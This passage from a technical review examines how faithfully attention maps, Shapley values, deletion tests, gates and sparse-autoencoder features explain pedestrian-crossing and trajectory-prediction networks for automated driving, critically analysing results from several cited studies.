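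Retraining also makes ROAR better at showing which inputs carry information for the task than which ones a particular trained predictor uses. Suppose a crossing predictor relies on the car's speed. A new network trained without the speed could learn to infer it from how fast the pedestrian's bounding box grows, and lose hardly any accuracy. Speed would then appear unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps and that redundant inputs can mask each other's importance. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's results have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

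Insertion tests have a related problem. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines whether a high score on a partly restored image comes from the same internal features as the original prediction. If it doesn't, the restored parts are enough to produce the answer, but the network may have computed it differently from the full image.

### Shuffling inputs across pedestrians

Deleting an input usually means setting it to zero, but a speed of zero describes a stationary car. In PIE, most pedestrians who cross do so in front of a stationary or slow-moving car, so setting the speed to zero would give a crossing predictor strong evidence that the pedestrian will cross.

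Permutation importance replaces the value with one from another sample, so every value is realistic. If $M$ is the network's accuracy on the original data and $M_j$ its accuracy after the $j$-th of $N$ shuffles, the importance of the shuffled input is

$$\mathrm{PI}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(M-M_j\right).$$

The combinations can still be unrealistic, such as a stationary car paired with a bounding box that grows as if the car were approaching at speed. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this problem by shuffling values only among similar situations, for example at junctions of the same type or among cars that were all accelerating. They tested five crossing predictors, including PCPA, on PIE. Each network predicted from half a second of video whether the pedestrian would cross.

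| Input shuffled | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 9.1 | 1.22 |
| Speed of the car | 5.1 | 2.11 |
| Image around the pedestrian | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| Body pose | 1.3 | 0.46 |

These four figures measure each input's importance to accuracy, averaged over the five networks and the different situations. The box clearly ranks first and pose last, but the difference between speed and image is small compared with the variation in the speed result. The figure for pose is low partly because the software that estimates body pose often fails when pedestrians are far away or partly hidden.

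The car's speed matters because a driver who sees that someone is about to cross slows down, and a network can learn to predict the crossing from that reaction. A network that Azarmi and colleagues trained on speed alone, with no information about the pedestrian, reached an AUC of 0.83. That is higher than three of the five full predictors they list, whose AUCs range from 0.75 to 0.91. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that such a model seems to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

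Azarmi and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. In the 17 cases where a pedestrian crossed in front of an accelerating car, PCPA was right 41 per cent of the time and the other four networks between 12 and 29 per cent. For cars that were slowing for a crossing pedestrian, the researchers also swapped in the speeds of cars driving steadily, which lowered the F1 score by 9.7 points and the AUC by 12.8. (AUC can be calculated only when both outcomes occur, so this group must have included some pedestrians who did not cross.) When they replaced speed with the rate at which the distance to the pedestrian changes, similar swaps reduced performance less, but the networks became no more accurate.

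This shortcut could be dangerous in a self-driving car, because the car's speed would depend partly on the prediction. If the network wrongly predicted that a pedestrian would wait, the car would keep its speed, and the steady speed would seem to confirm the prediction.

Shuffling speeds only within similar situations can miss how much the network relies on speed. Among stationary cars, every speed is zero, so shuffling changes nothing and the measured importance of speed is exactly zero, even though the network may rely most on the car being stationary. Exchanging speeds between situations reveals this but produces less realistic combinations of inputs.

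Azarmi and colleagues did not score attention weights, although PCPA has one for each input type. Shuffling the box input lowered PCPA's AUC by 7.2 points, compared with 4.5 for speed, 4.3 for the image and 1.1 for pose. Comparing the average attention weights with these drops would be a simple first check. It couldn't show whether the weights are right for an individual pedestrian, and the drops measure each input's importance to accuracy, not to the model's output. But if pose had the highest average weight, that would be a reason not to trust the weights as an explanation without further tests.

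Recent papers on crossing prediction still mostly interpret attention without such checks. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) shows higher attention on frames 12 to 16 of a video and says this matches the richer information in the final frames. This explanation is plausible, and it could be tested by shuffling those frames between pedestrians and then shuffling earlier ones.

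### When attention and SHAP disagree

In *Ring-based Spatial Transformer*, Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan (2026) predicted how many walking trips people make near a railway station, not where any individual will walk. They divided the surroundings of 100 Tokyo stations into eight rings, each 100 metres wide, and gave the network the floor area of 15 types of building in each ring. They then compared the last layer's attention weights with Shapley values estimated with SHAP.

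The ring closest to the station received the most attention, with an average weight of 0.155. But SHAP ranked commercial buildings 700 to 800 metres away first, and only one of its top 20 features came from the closest ring. Nakayama and colleagues consider SHAP the more reliable guide to what contributes to the prediction, but say they cannot explain why the ring with the most attention contributes so little.

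The two results conflict less than they seem to. Equal weights would be 0.125 per ring, and the lowest was 0.113, so attention hardly distinguishes between the rings. The closest ring attends most to the outermost one, so after mixing across three layers, part of the attention it receives may reflect buildings further out. The network then averages all eight representations equally, and residual connections bypass the attention weights. SHAP scored 120 separate features, so a ring whose influence is spread over many types of building could be missing from the top 20 and still matter in total.

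When the two rankings disagree, at least one is a poor guide to any given quantity, but the disagreement does not show which. SHAP is the more credible guide to how inputs change the output, because it is based on replacing them. Its results still depend on the 50 stations that supplied the replacement values, and on how the method treats types of building that tend to occur together. The network's accuracy also varied widely between training runs. Its average $R^2$ on new stations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, was 0.152 over 30 runs, and Nakayama and colleagues analysed the best run, at 0.835. Another run might have produced different rankings from both methods.

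Replacing all the buildings in one ring at a time with those of another station and rerunning the network would test both rankings the same way. If the predicted number of trips changes most when the outermost ring is replaced, SHAP was the better guide to that effect, and if it changes most when the closest ring is replaced, attention was.

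## Shapley values and agent removal in trajectory forecasting

Deleting one object at a time misses redundant causes, as at the T-junction where either of two approaching cars was enough to prevent a left turn. Shapley values avoid this by measuring what an input adds to many subsets of the other inputs. Two research teams have applied Shapley values to trajectory predictors, and a third has deleted whole groups of agents from predictors' inputs.

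### Sharing credit between two cars

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. For input $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the value of the quantity to be explained when the network receives only the inputs in $S$. The formula gives the average change in $v$ when input $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

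Suppose two cars approach the van's junction from opposite sides. The network predicts that the van will slow down by 6 metres per second if its input includes either car or both, and not at all if it includes neither. Car A contributes 6 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Car B's value is also 3, but deleting either car alone from the full input does not change the prediction.

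*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of interacting agents, lists the properties that make these values attractive. They add up to the total effect (here 6), and identical agents get identical values. But Shapley values don't reveal how the inputs interact:

| Case | Slowdown with A alone | With B alone | With both | Change if one is deleted | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
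| Either car is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Effects add up | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both cars are needed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Exact values require running the network on every subset of neighbours, which means 16 runs for four neighbours and almost 17 million for 24. Researchers usually sample some orders instead. In the first case above, a single order gives one car 6 and the other 0, so the typical sampling error is $3/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ random orders, or about 0.95 for ten orders and 0.3 for a hundred. The estimate for an agent with a small true value can easily have the wrong sign.

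### Credit for the output or for the accuracy

In the example, $v$ is the predicted slowdown, so the values describe the network's output. Both Shapley studies of trajectory predictors use the prediction error instead, and so measure how much each neighbour improves the forecast. The result then also depends on what the driver went on to do. If either car is enough to make the network predict a slowdown of 6, the cars' values could be any of these:

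| What the van's driver did | Error without the cars | Error with either or both | Shapley value of each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed by 6 m/s | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| Slowed by 3 m/s | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not slow | 0 | 6 | −3 |

A positive value means that a car reduced the error. The cars had the same effect on the network's output all three times. An agent with a value of zero or less may therefore have moved the predicted path a long way, so an overlay that highlights it may be faithful. A value clearly above or below zero is easier to interpret, because the error changes only if the output does.

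### Predictors that gained nothing from neighbours

Makansi and colleagues studied three predictors published in 2020 (Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet) and a modified version of Trajectron++. They used three common datasets. ETH-UCY contains pedestrians in five places, SDD contains people and vehicles filmed by drone on the Stanford campus, and nuScenes contains city traffic.

They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target agent inside the network. They rejected zeros, averages and random samples as replacements because these still pass some signal to the network. For the target agent's own past, they used a stationary agent as the baseline.

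Since the neighbours differ from scene to scene, Makansi and colleagues took the highest Shapley value among them in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. They call the result the social interaction score:

$$\phi_{\text{social}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\,\phi_j\Big].$$

As a control, they added a random agent from another scene or another moment, which should contribute nothing.

On all three datasets, the social interaction score was close to zero and almost the same as the random agent's contribution. Removing all the neighbours at once also barely changed minADE, except on SportVU, a dataset of professional basketball games.

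| Predictor | Data | minADE with neighbours | minADE without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++ | SDD | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet | SDD (in pixels) | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++, modified | Basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

The near-zero scores suggest that the neighbours hardly moved the forecasts, and they are stronger evidence of this than accuracy measures usually provide. If neighbours had pushed the predicted paths around at random, some would have pushed them towards the true path by luck, which would have raised the maximum. This reasoning applies best to Trajectron++, where Makansi and colleagues used the NLL, which covers the whole predicted distribution. For PECNet they had to use minADE, which can stay the same even when most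 of the predicted paths move.

The random agent is a weak control on the first three datasets, because it is bound to match real neighbours that contribute nothing. It is more useful for basketball, where real players clearly contributed more than a random one. In one counterattack, three players and the ball improved the forecast considerably, while another player, who ran the opposite way from the target, made it worse.

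Makansi and colleagues write that these predictors are "unable to reason about interactions" on the common datasets. Their results suggest that the data are at least partly responsible, since Trajectron++ learned to use other players in basketball. When they retrained it on ETH-UCY without neighbours, its average error stayed at 0.30 metres. A network can't learn much from neighbours if they barely help to predict the paths in its training data. But average error misses some benefits. In Kothari and colleagues' experiments, information about neighbours more than halved collisions while reducing average error by only a few centimetres.

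The stationary baseline also distorts the Shapley values of both the target and its neighbours. If the van is moving at 8 metres per second, a forecast based on a stationary van will be about 24 metres off after three seconds. The van's past then gets credit for correcting that error, even though knowing its current speed would have been enough. A neighbour joins before the target's real past in half of all orders, so half the weight in the neighbour's Shapley value comes from scenes in which a moving target appears to stand still. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because it keeps the target's past intact.

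### What this means for attention maps of PECNet

PECNet has attention weights that someone could draw as an overlay. Mangalam, Girase and colleagues (2020), in *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination*, describe how it works. It first estimates several possible endpoints for each pedestrian from that pedestrian's own past. It then updates each pedestrian's representation $X_k$, which includes the endpoint, with information about people nearby:

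$$X_k\leftarrow X_k+\sum_j\alpha_{kj}\,g(X_j).$$

The weights $\alpha_{kj}$ cover the pedestrian and their neighbours and add up to 1. The published formula has $g(X_k)$ inside the sum, which would give the neighbours no influence on the result, but the text describes a sum over neighbours. A final network fills in the path to the endpoint.

Softmax gives every nearby person a positive weight, so an attention map of an SDD scene always shows some colour on the neighbours. But removing all of them changed the error by only 0.01 pixels, so the map would be a poor guide to whose presence improved the forecast. It might still be a fair guide to which neighbours changed the predicted paths, which Makansi and colleagues did not measure.

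Mangalam and colleagues reported a slightly lower error on SDD with this attention step (10.23 pixels) than without it (10.56 pixels). But leaving out the step also removes layers that process the pedestrian's own representation, so the neighbours may not be responsible for the difference.

PECNet predicts the endpoint before it uses any information about neighbours, so attention weights on neighbours also cannot explain why it predicts, for example, that a pedestrian will end up across the road. On the basketball data, removing the other players raised minADE from 7.95 to 9.78 but left the error at the endpoint unchanged at 17.38.

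### Deleting agents that people consider irrelevant

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAgents*, used human judgement to decide which agents a predictor should be able to do without. They studied forecasts of the recording car's own path in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which was recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every agent that would influence a human driver in any way. They were supposed to mark an agent when in doubt, and an agent counted as "causal" if at least one person marked it. Even so, only 13 per cent of all agents were causal, and 24 per cent of those were marked by only one person.

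Roelofs and colleagues then deleted different groups of agents and reran several predictors. One of them, MultiPath++, had a minADE of 0.376 metres before any deletion.

| Agents deleted | minADE afterwards | Average change per scene, up or down | Scenes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.425 m | 0.153 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal agents as there were causal ones | 0.378 m | 0.062 m | 49.6% |
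| All stationary agents | 0.387 m | 0.094 m | 51.0% |

Deleting all the non-causal agents raised the average error by only 0.019 metres, because large increases in some scenes were mostly cancelled out by large decreases in others. The error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. The average size of the change was 0.141 metres, or 37.5 per cent of the original minADE. In each scene, the error of the best of the six predicted paths can change only if at least one path moves by at least as much. So although these figures measure accuracy, they show that agents most people would ignore influence the output.

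Deleting non-causal agents changed the error by less than half as much as deleting the same number of causal agents. Roelofs and colleagues also compared the two sets of six paths by drawing them on a grid and counting the cells they shared. By this measure, which doesn't require a recorded path, deleting a few non-causal agents again changed the predictions least.

Removing the non-causal agents had some strange effects, such as one network predicting a right turn in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that predictors may use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they also receive a detailed map. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suspected something similar about pedestrians on the pavement. If a predictor uses parked cars this way, a faithful overlay would highlight them, and most viewers would think the overlay was wrong.

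### Are the irrelevant agents really irrelevant?

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to this test. The first is that labellers miss indirect causes. Someone may slow down for a pedestrian who has swerved around a third person, so the third person matters too. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not expect labellers to think through such chains. In a queue of five cars, for example, they expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front.

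The second objection is that the test overlooks redundancy, because people labelled the agents individually but the test removes them together. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians who follow a collision-avoidance rule, so they could rerun a scene without certain people and see what the target would really have done. Removing more than two neighbours who made no difference individually often changed the target's path, and a predictor is right to change its forecast when that happens.

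Rahimi and colleagues labelled a simulated neighbour non-causal if deleting that neighbour alone changed almost nothing, so two people blocking the same path would both count as non-causal. Roelofs and colleagues give this case as a reason not to rely on single deletions. The problem is probably smaller in the Waymo labels than in the simulation, because a human labeller would probably mark both people as causal.

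Rahimi and colleagues also measured how well six predictors estimated the effect of removing each neighbour from the simulation. They compared the shift in the predicted path with the shift in the target's real path. The average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for causal ones, on the same scale as ADE. They conclude that predictors are already fairly robust to irrelevant agents when removed one at a time. However, a network that ignored every neighbour would score perfectly on the non-causal ones. The errors for causal neighbours are more informative, because they arose mainly from underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones.

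### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour in more recent vehicle predictors, mostly using the NLL. They call neighbours that reduce the error "Super Agents" and the others "Confounding Agents". They then ran each predictor with all the neighbours, with only the Super Agents and with none. The table shows minADE in metres, averaged over several training runs.

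| Predictor | Data | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop (predicts two agents jointly) | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

For QEANet, removing every neighbour raised the error by only 6 per cent, while keeping just the helpful ones lowered it by 9 per cent. Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse and nearly cancel the benefit of the few that help.

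That description fits the two nuScenes predictors much better than the Waymo ones. Removing all the neighbours raised MTR's error by 28 per cent, while removing only the harmful ones reduced it by 0.005 metres, much less than the variation between training runs. EDA's results were similar. BeTop benefited greatly from neighbours but also improved noticeably when the harmful ones were removed.

Some of MTR's 28 per cent may arise because predictors see few empty roads in training. Roelofs and colleagues suggest the same explanation for part of their results. When they randomly dropped some stationary agents during training, one version of MultiPath++ became more accurate and less sensitive to deletions. Retraining MTR without neighbours would show how much of its benefit comes from information that only neighbours provide.

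### Choosing neighbours with hindsight

Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they used the recorded future path to decide which neighbours were helpful. This can make the gain look larger than any real predictor could achieve.

Suppose that without neighbours, the network's forecast for the van is 0.4 metres to the right of its true path. Four neighbours carry no useful information, but each shifts the forecast by 0.2 metres, two to the left and two to the right. With all four, the shifts cancel and the error remains 0.4 metres. If someone who knows the true path keeps only the two that shift the forecast left, the error drops to zero. This selection makes two uninformative neighbours seem very helpful and the other two seem harmful.

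Part of QEANet's improvement from 1.053 to 0.961 metres may come from selecting neighbours in hindsight. Borrowing neighbours from other scenes, as Makansi and colleagues did, and then selecting the "helpful" ones would show how much improvement hindsight produces by itself. Comparing all neighbours with none involves no such selection, so the difference of about 0.06 metres shows that QEANet's neighbours did provide some useful information.

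The finding is still meaningful despite the selection effect, because neighbours can only seem helpful by luck if they move the forecast without good reason, which is a fault in a predictor. But 0.961 metres is not a realistic target for a better network.

### Reconciling the two Shapley studies

On nuScenes, both groups found that predictors lost little accuracy without neighbouring agents (nothing measurable for Trajectron++, 6 per cent for QEANet and 8 per cent for LAformer), but they disagree about the reason. Makansi and colleagues found that even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, whereas Jost and colleagues found that neighbours made substantial contributions that largely cancelled out.

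Both explanations can be right because the predictors differ. The original Trajectron++ merges information about all neighbours of the same type before using it to forecast the target's path. The forecasting tasks probably also differed in difficulty. The social interaction score keeps only the highest value in each scene, so it cannot show how many neighbours make the forecast worse.

The Waymo results show that "you mostly walk alone" isn't true of trajectory predictors in general. The basketball experiment changed the data but kept the same type of network, so it is good evidence that the data matter. QEANet on nuScenes and MTR on Waymo differ in both network and data, so the difference in results could come from either. An overlay that highlights a neighbour is therefore more believable for MTR than for PECNet, but neither group tested whether attention picks out the right neighbour.

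### Different training runs, different helpful agents

Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starting points and counted how many of the five networks each neighbour helped. Agreement between the networks was close to chance. If each result were a coin toss, all five would agree on one neighbour in 16. Repeating the analysis on a single network with different random numbers gave mostly consistent results, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between networks.

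They conclude that the networks learned different ways of making decisions. The test doesn't prove this, though it may be true. Suppose that without neighbours, one network's forecast is 0.3 metres too far left and another's is 0.3 metres too far right. If including a cyclist shifts both forecasts 0.2 metres to the right, the first network's error shrinks and the second's grows, although both responded in the same way. The test also counts only whether a value is above or below zero, so many of the disagreements may involve distant agents with tiny effects. Comparing the size and direction of the shifts across the five networks would show whether they make decisions differently.

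If the five networks do use different neighbours, overlays that highlight the same plausible pedestrian for all of them must be wrong about at least one. Such a difference would also undermine the assumption, described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process.

A comparison with the human labels has a similar weakness. For MTR, agents labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve accuracy, and non-causal agents matched chance. Jost and colleagues infer that the network doesn't prioritise causally relevant agents. But when they deleted the causal agents, minADE changed by an average of 61.7 per cent. Deleting the non-causal agents, which are usually far more numerous, changed it by 12.7 per cent. MTR evidently responds much more strongly to the agents that people consider important, even if this doesn't always improve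 its forecast.

### Limiting the information from neighbours

To reduce the influence of harmful neighbours, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck to each predictor. Unlike methods that gate out agents classified as non-causal, it compresses the neighbours' representations, and it needs no labels. If $U$ is the information about the neighbours, $H$ the target's own past, $Y$ its future path and $C$ the compressed version of $U$, training minimises

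$$\beta\,I(C;U\mid H)-I(C;Y\mid H).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another, here given $H$. The first term penalises keeping any information about the neighbours, and the second rewards keeping information that helps predict the path. $\beta$ controls how strict the bottleneck is.

The bottleneck reduced minADE from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA on the full range of Waymo scenes. QEANet improved slightly, but it improved about as much when it received no neighbours, so better use of neighbours doesn't explain the gain. The bottleneck increased minADE from 0.948 to 0.985 metres for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. With the bottleneck, LAformer had a better NLL without neighbours (34.0) than with all of them (35.7).

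It did make MTR and EDA somewhat less sensitive to the deletion of non-causal agents. The average change in minADE fell from 12.7 to 11.6 per cent for MTR and from 17.0 to 14.8 per cent for EDA. But which neighbours helped MTR still varied between training runs, and the causal agents were no more likely to be among them.

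## Gates, bottlenecks and internal features as alternatives to overlays

Jost and colleagues added an information bottleneck to their predictors that compresses what the network learns about neighbours, but it doesn't show which neighbours' information passes through. Other researchers have redesigned the network to show this, hoping that the display will be accurate by construction. Still others keep the network unchanged and search its internal representations for features that people can name.

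### What a closed gate guarantees

Ordinary attention gives every neighbour a positive weight, and later layers can amplify whatever little comes through. A gate is a separate number $g_j$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a neighbour's contribution:

$$z=\sum_j g_j\,\alpha_j\,v_j .$$

If $g_j$ is 0, neighbour $j$'s value vector cannot enter $z$, whatever its attention weight, but if $g_j$ is 1, the neighbour may contribute a lot or nothing. A map of gates is therefore more reliable evidence that an omitted agent did not contribute to $z$ than that a highlighted agent did.

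Closing a neighbour's gate blocks only one of the routes by which it can affect the output. In the earlier example with neighbours A, B and C, closing A's gate leaves an output of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 metres. Deleting A also redistributes its weight to B and C, which gives 1.00 metre. So A still lowers the output by 0.70 metres when its gate is closed. If the model applied the gates before normalising the weights to sum to 1, closing A's gate would have the same effect in that layer as deleting A. But A's motion may also have entered B's representation in an earlier layer, or helped to decide whether B's gate opens.

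### The Attentional Bottleneck

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) modifies ChauffeurNet, a planner that receives the scene as a stack of top-down images, including the road map, traffic lights and other road users. The modified network assigns softmax attention weights to a grid of 50 by 50 cells, multiplies each cell's features by its weight, and sums the results into a single vector. Other road users can influence the planned path only through this vector, the bottleneck. Lane geometry also has a second branch that bypasses the bottleneck, because forcing the road map through it either spread the attention out or made the planner worse.

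Adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet reduced its accuracy, while the bottleneck version was slightly more accurate than the original. Its maps were also much sparser, which Kim and Bansal measured by entropy, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log\alpha_i$. Entropy is 7.8 when all 2,500 cells have equal weight and 2.3 when the weight is split equally among ten cells. But when they added information about each cell's position, the maps became sparser and the paths slightly less accurate, which they describe as "some tension" between sparsity and accuracy.

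The conflict was sharper when they also trained the network to forecast the motion of other road users. That task requires attention to every object, but the map was meant to show only the objects that matter for the car's own path. They gave forecasting its own attention branch, though they also fed that branch's output into the bottleneck. A trajectory predictor that forecasts all agents at once would face the same problem unless each target agent had its own map.

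Kim and Bansal tested accuracy and sparsity, and judged plausibility by eye. They did not test faithfulness, and a map concentrated on the wrong car would still score well on entropy. They also edited some scenes. When they removed the vehicles ahead, for example, the attention moved to a stop sign, which shows that the map responds to the scene. To show that the planner had been slowing for those vehicles, they would have had to report how far the planned path moved.

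In some scenes, the map gave little weight to the oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal say that either the planner did not take those lanes into account or the map failed to explain the planner. We can't tell which from this design, because lane geometry also reaches the planner through the second branch. A vehicle in those lanes could still affect the planner even where the map is pale, because softmax weights never reach exactly zero, unlike gates that can close.

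### CRiTIC's gates between agents

CRiTIC, a trajectory predictor by Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, comes closer to a real gate. A separate network looks at all the agents and estimates, for every pair, whether one influences the other. These estimates form a matrix $A$ that gates the attention between agents:

$$Z=(\Phi\odot A)\,V+\eta\,\big(\Phi\odot(1-A)\big)\,N .$$

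$\Phi$ holds the ordinary attention weights, $V$ the normalised values and $N$ random noise. During training, the second term replaces whatever the gates shut out with noise, so relying on a closed link makes the forecast worse. Another penalty pushes the share of open links towards a low preset level. After training, $\eta$ is zero and a threshold turns each gate fully on or off.

The gates apply after softmax, so by this formula an agent whose gate is closed still takes up attention weight, like neighbour A. The published pictures also colour agents by their estimated likelihood of being causal, before the threshold is applied. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent at 0.45 would appear in a medium shade even though its gate was closed.

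CRiTIC defines causes by Granger causality, which holds when one agent's past helps predict another's future beyond what the second agent's own past reveals. By that definition, the two cars slowing beside the van for an unseen red light can count as causes of its braking. That may be right for explaining a predictor, but labeling the cars "causal" on an overlay would suggest that the van's driver was reacting to them.

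Ahmadi and colleagues built CRiTIC on the predictor MTR. To test robustness, they deleted every agent that annotators for Roelofs and colleagues had considered non-causal. The table shows results for forecasts of the recording car's trajectory on Waymo data.

| Predictor | Links kept open | minADE | Average change after deletion | Change relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | no gates | 0.339 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
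| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

Closing more gates made the forecasts less sensitive to these agents but also less accurate. (On the standard Waymo benchmark, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR.) Ahmadi and colleagues warn against judging a model by robustness alone, since a network that ignored all other agents would be 100 per cent robust.

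This deletion test doesn't test the gates, because human annotators chose which agents to delete. Deleting the agents behind closed gates, and then those behind open ones, would have tested them. The gates also may not explain all of the gain, because CRiTIC was still more robust than the other predictors with every gate open. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that training had already directed its attention to the same agents.

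They also tested plausibility by comparing the gate estimates with the human labels. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373. A random ranking would score about 0.13 if 13 per cent of agents were causal, as in the full set of labels. The estimates therefore match the labels much better than chance, but not closely. Lanes have no gates, although in several predictors they matter far more to accuracy than neighbours do.

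### When the pattern of gates gives away the answer

Gates trained together with the predictor can encode the answer in their choice of inputs, a problem that ordinary attention maps don't have to the same degree. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods in which one network selects the important inputs and a second network predicts from the selection alone. In one case the selector passed on a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network still identified the digit with 96 per cent accuracy. One pixel of a digit can't carry that much information, so the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

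They also proved that such a pair of networks, if trained to select as little as possible, will leave out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) call a related group "switch features". Their example is the temperature at a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cold weather and iced tea sales in warm weather. The selector can hide the temperature whenever it is warm, and the predictor learns that a hidden temperature means warm weather.

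A predictor with gates could do the same. Suppose the van follows the car ahead unless a cyclist is crossing. The gating network detects the cyclist and closes the link to the car ahead, and the forecasting layers learn that this closed link means the van will stop. The cyclist's gate stays closed, so the overlay omits the cyclist, who determined the forecast. Four gates have 16 on-off patterns, which is enough to signal a manoeuvre but too few to encode an exact path.

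Ellinson and colleagues replace hidden inputs with random draws from the data, so that the predictor can't easily tell what is hidden, and found no leakage in their experiments. CRiTIC's training noise may help in a similar way, though it is not drawn from real agents and is switched off after training. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test for leakage. Jethani and colleagues propose a suitable test, which trains a separate predictor on random subsets of the inputs and then gives it only the selected ones. If this predictor's forecasts for the van were much worse than CRiTIC's, the pattern of gates itself would probably be carrying information.

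### Attention guided by a rule

In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) complain that attention maps look wrong. In one Argoverse 2 scene, a predictor called HPTR gave little attention to the agent in front of the target and a lot to one far behind. They conclude that the agent in front "barely influences the prediction", which treats the attention weight as a measure of influence, but they did not test this by deleting either agent.

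Their remedy is a rule that scores each neighbour's importance, $\beta_{ij}$. The score is high for a neighbour inside an egg-shaped zone around the target that stretches along its direction of travel, or when the target is moving into the neighbour's own zone. The last attention layer of the encoder then uses a mixture,

$$\alpha^{\text{used}}_{ij}=\sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}+(1-\sigma_{ij})\,\beta_{ij},$$

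where the network learns $\sigma_{ij}$, and an extra penalty during training pulls the result towards the rule.

The map shows weights that the network does compute with, but training forces the map to look sensible. If a pedestrian whom the rule ranks highly doesn't help the network predict, the network can learn to give that pedestrian a value vector close to zero, so the attention weight has little effect. Baden and colleagues also leave the earlier layers unconstrained, and agents' information can already mix there.

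Baden and colleagues measure interpretability by the correlation between a forecast's error and the average difference between its attention weights and the rule's scores. The correlation was 0.13 when the model was trained without the rule and 0.23 when it was trained with it, but only 0.12 in the final model, which also has separate layers for each type of road user and limits on physically impossible motion. Even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in error. Crowding could produce some of the correlation, because the attention weights and the rule's scores each add up to 1, so the average difference cannot exceed $2/n$ for $n$ neighbours. The measure might help to flag doubtful forecasts, as Baden and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't test faithfulness, and they report no deletion test of the attention weights.

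### Searching the network for named features

MulCPred's concept weights depend on concepts built into the network. A sparse autoencoder looks for something similar in a network that is already trained. Individual numbers in a representation $x$ tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder re-expresses $x$ as a longer or differently arranged list of features $u$, only a few of which may be active at once:

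$$u=\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,u .$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers can then change one feature, feed the altered $\hat x$ into the remaining layers and see what happens to the predicted path.

*Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small version of Wayformer, a trajectory predictor. Of the autoencoder's 49,152 features, 26,999 were ever active, and at most 128 can be active in one scene. Using the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the predicted path by 26 centimetres on average, so the features describe a slightly different predictor from the original.

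They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. One seemed to represent slight right turns and another dense traffic, but some had no clear meaning and one appeared to respond to a single recorded scenario. Naming features this way has the same weakness as judging overlays by eye. They also tested feature 6958, which was most active in left turns, by raising its activation in randomly chosen scenes. This shifted the forecasts towards left turns and moved the paths much more than changing other features did.

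The intervention shows that this feature can cause a predicted left turn, but not what made the network predict one in an unaltered scene. The label "left turn" also describes the forecast rather than a road user or lane that led to it.

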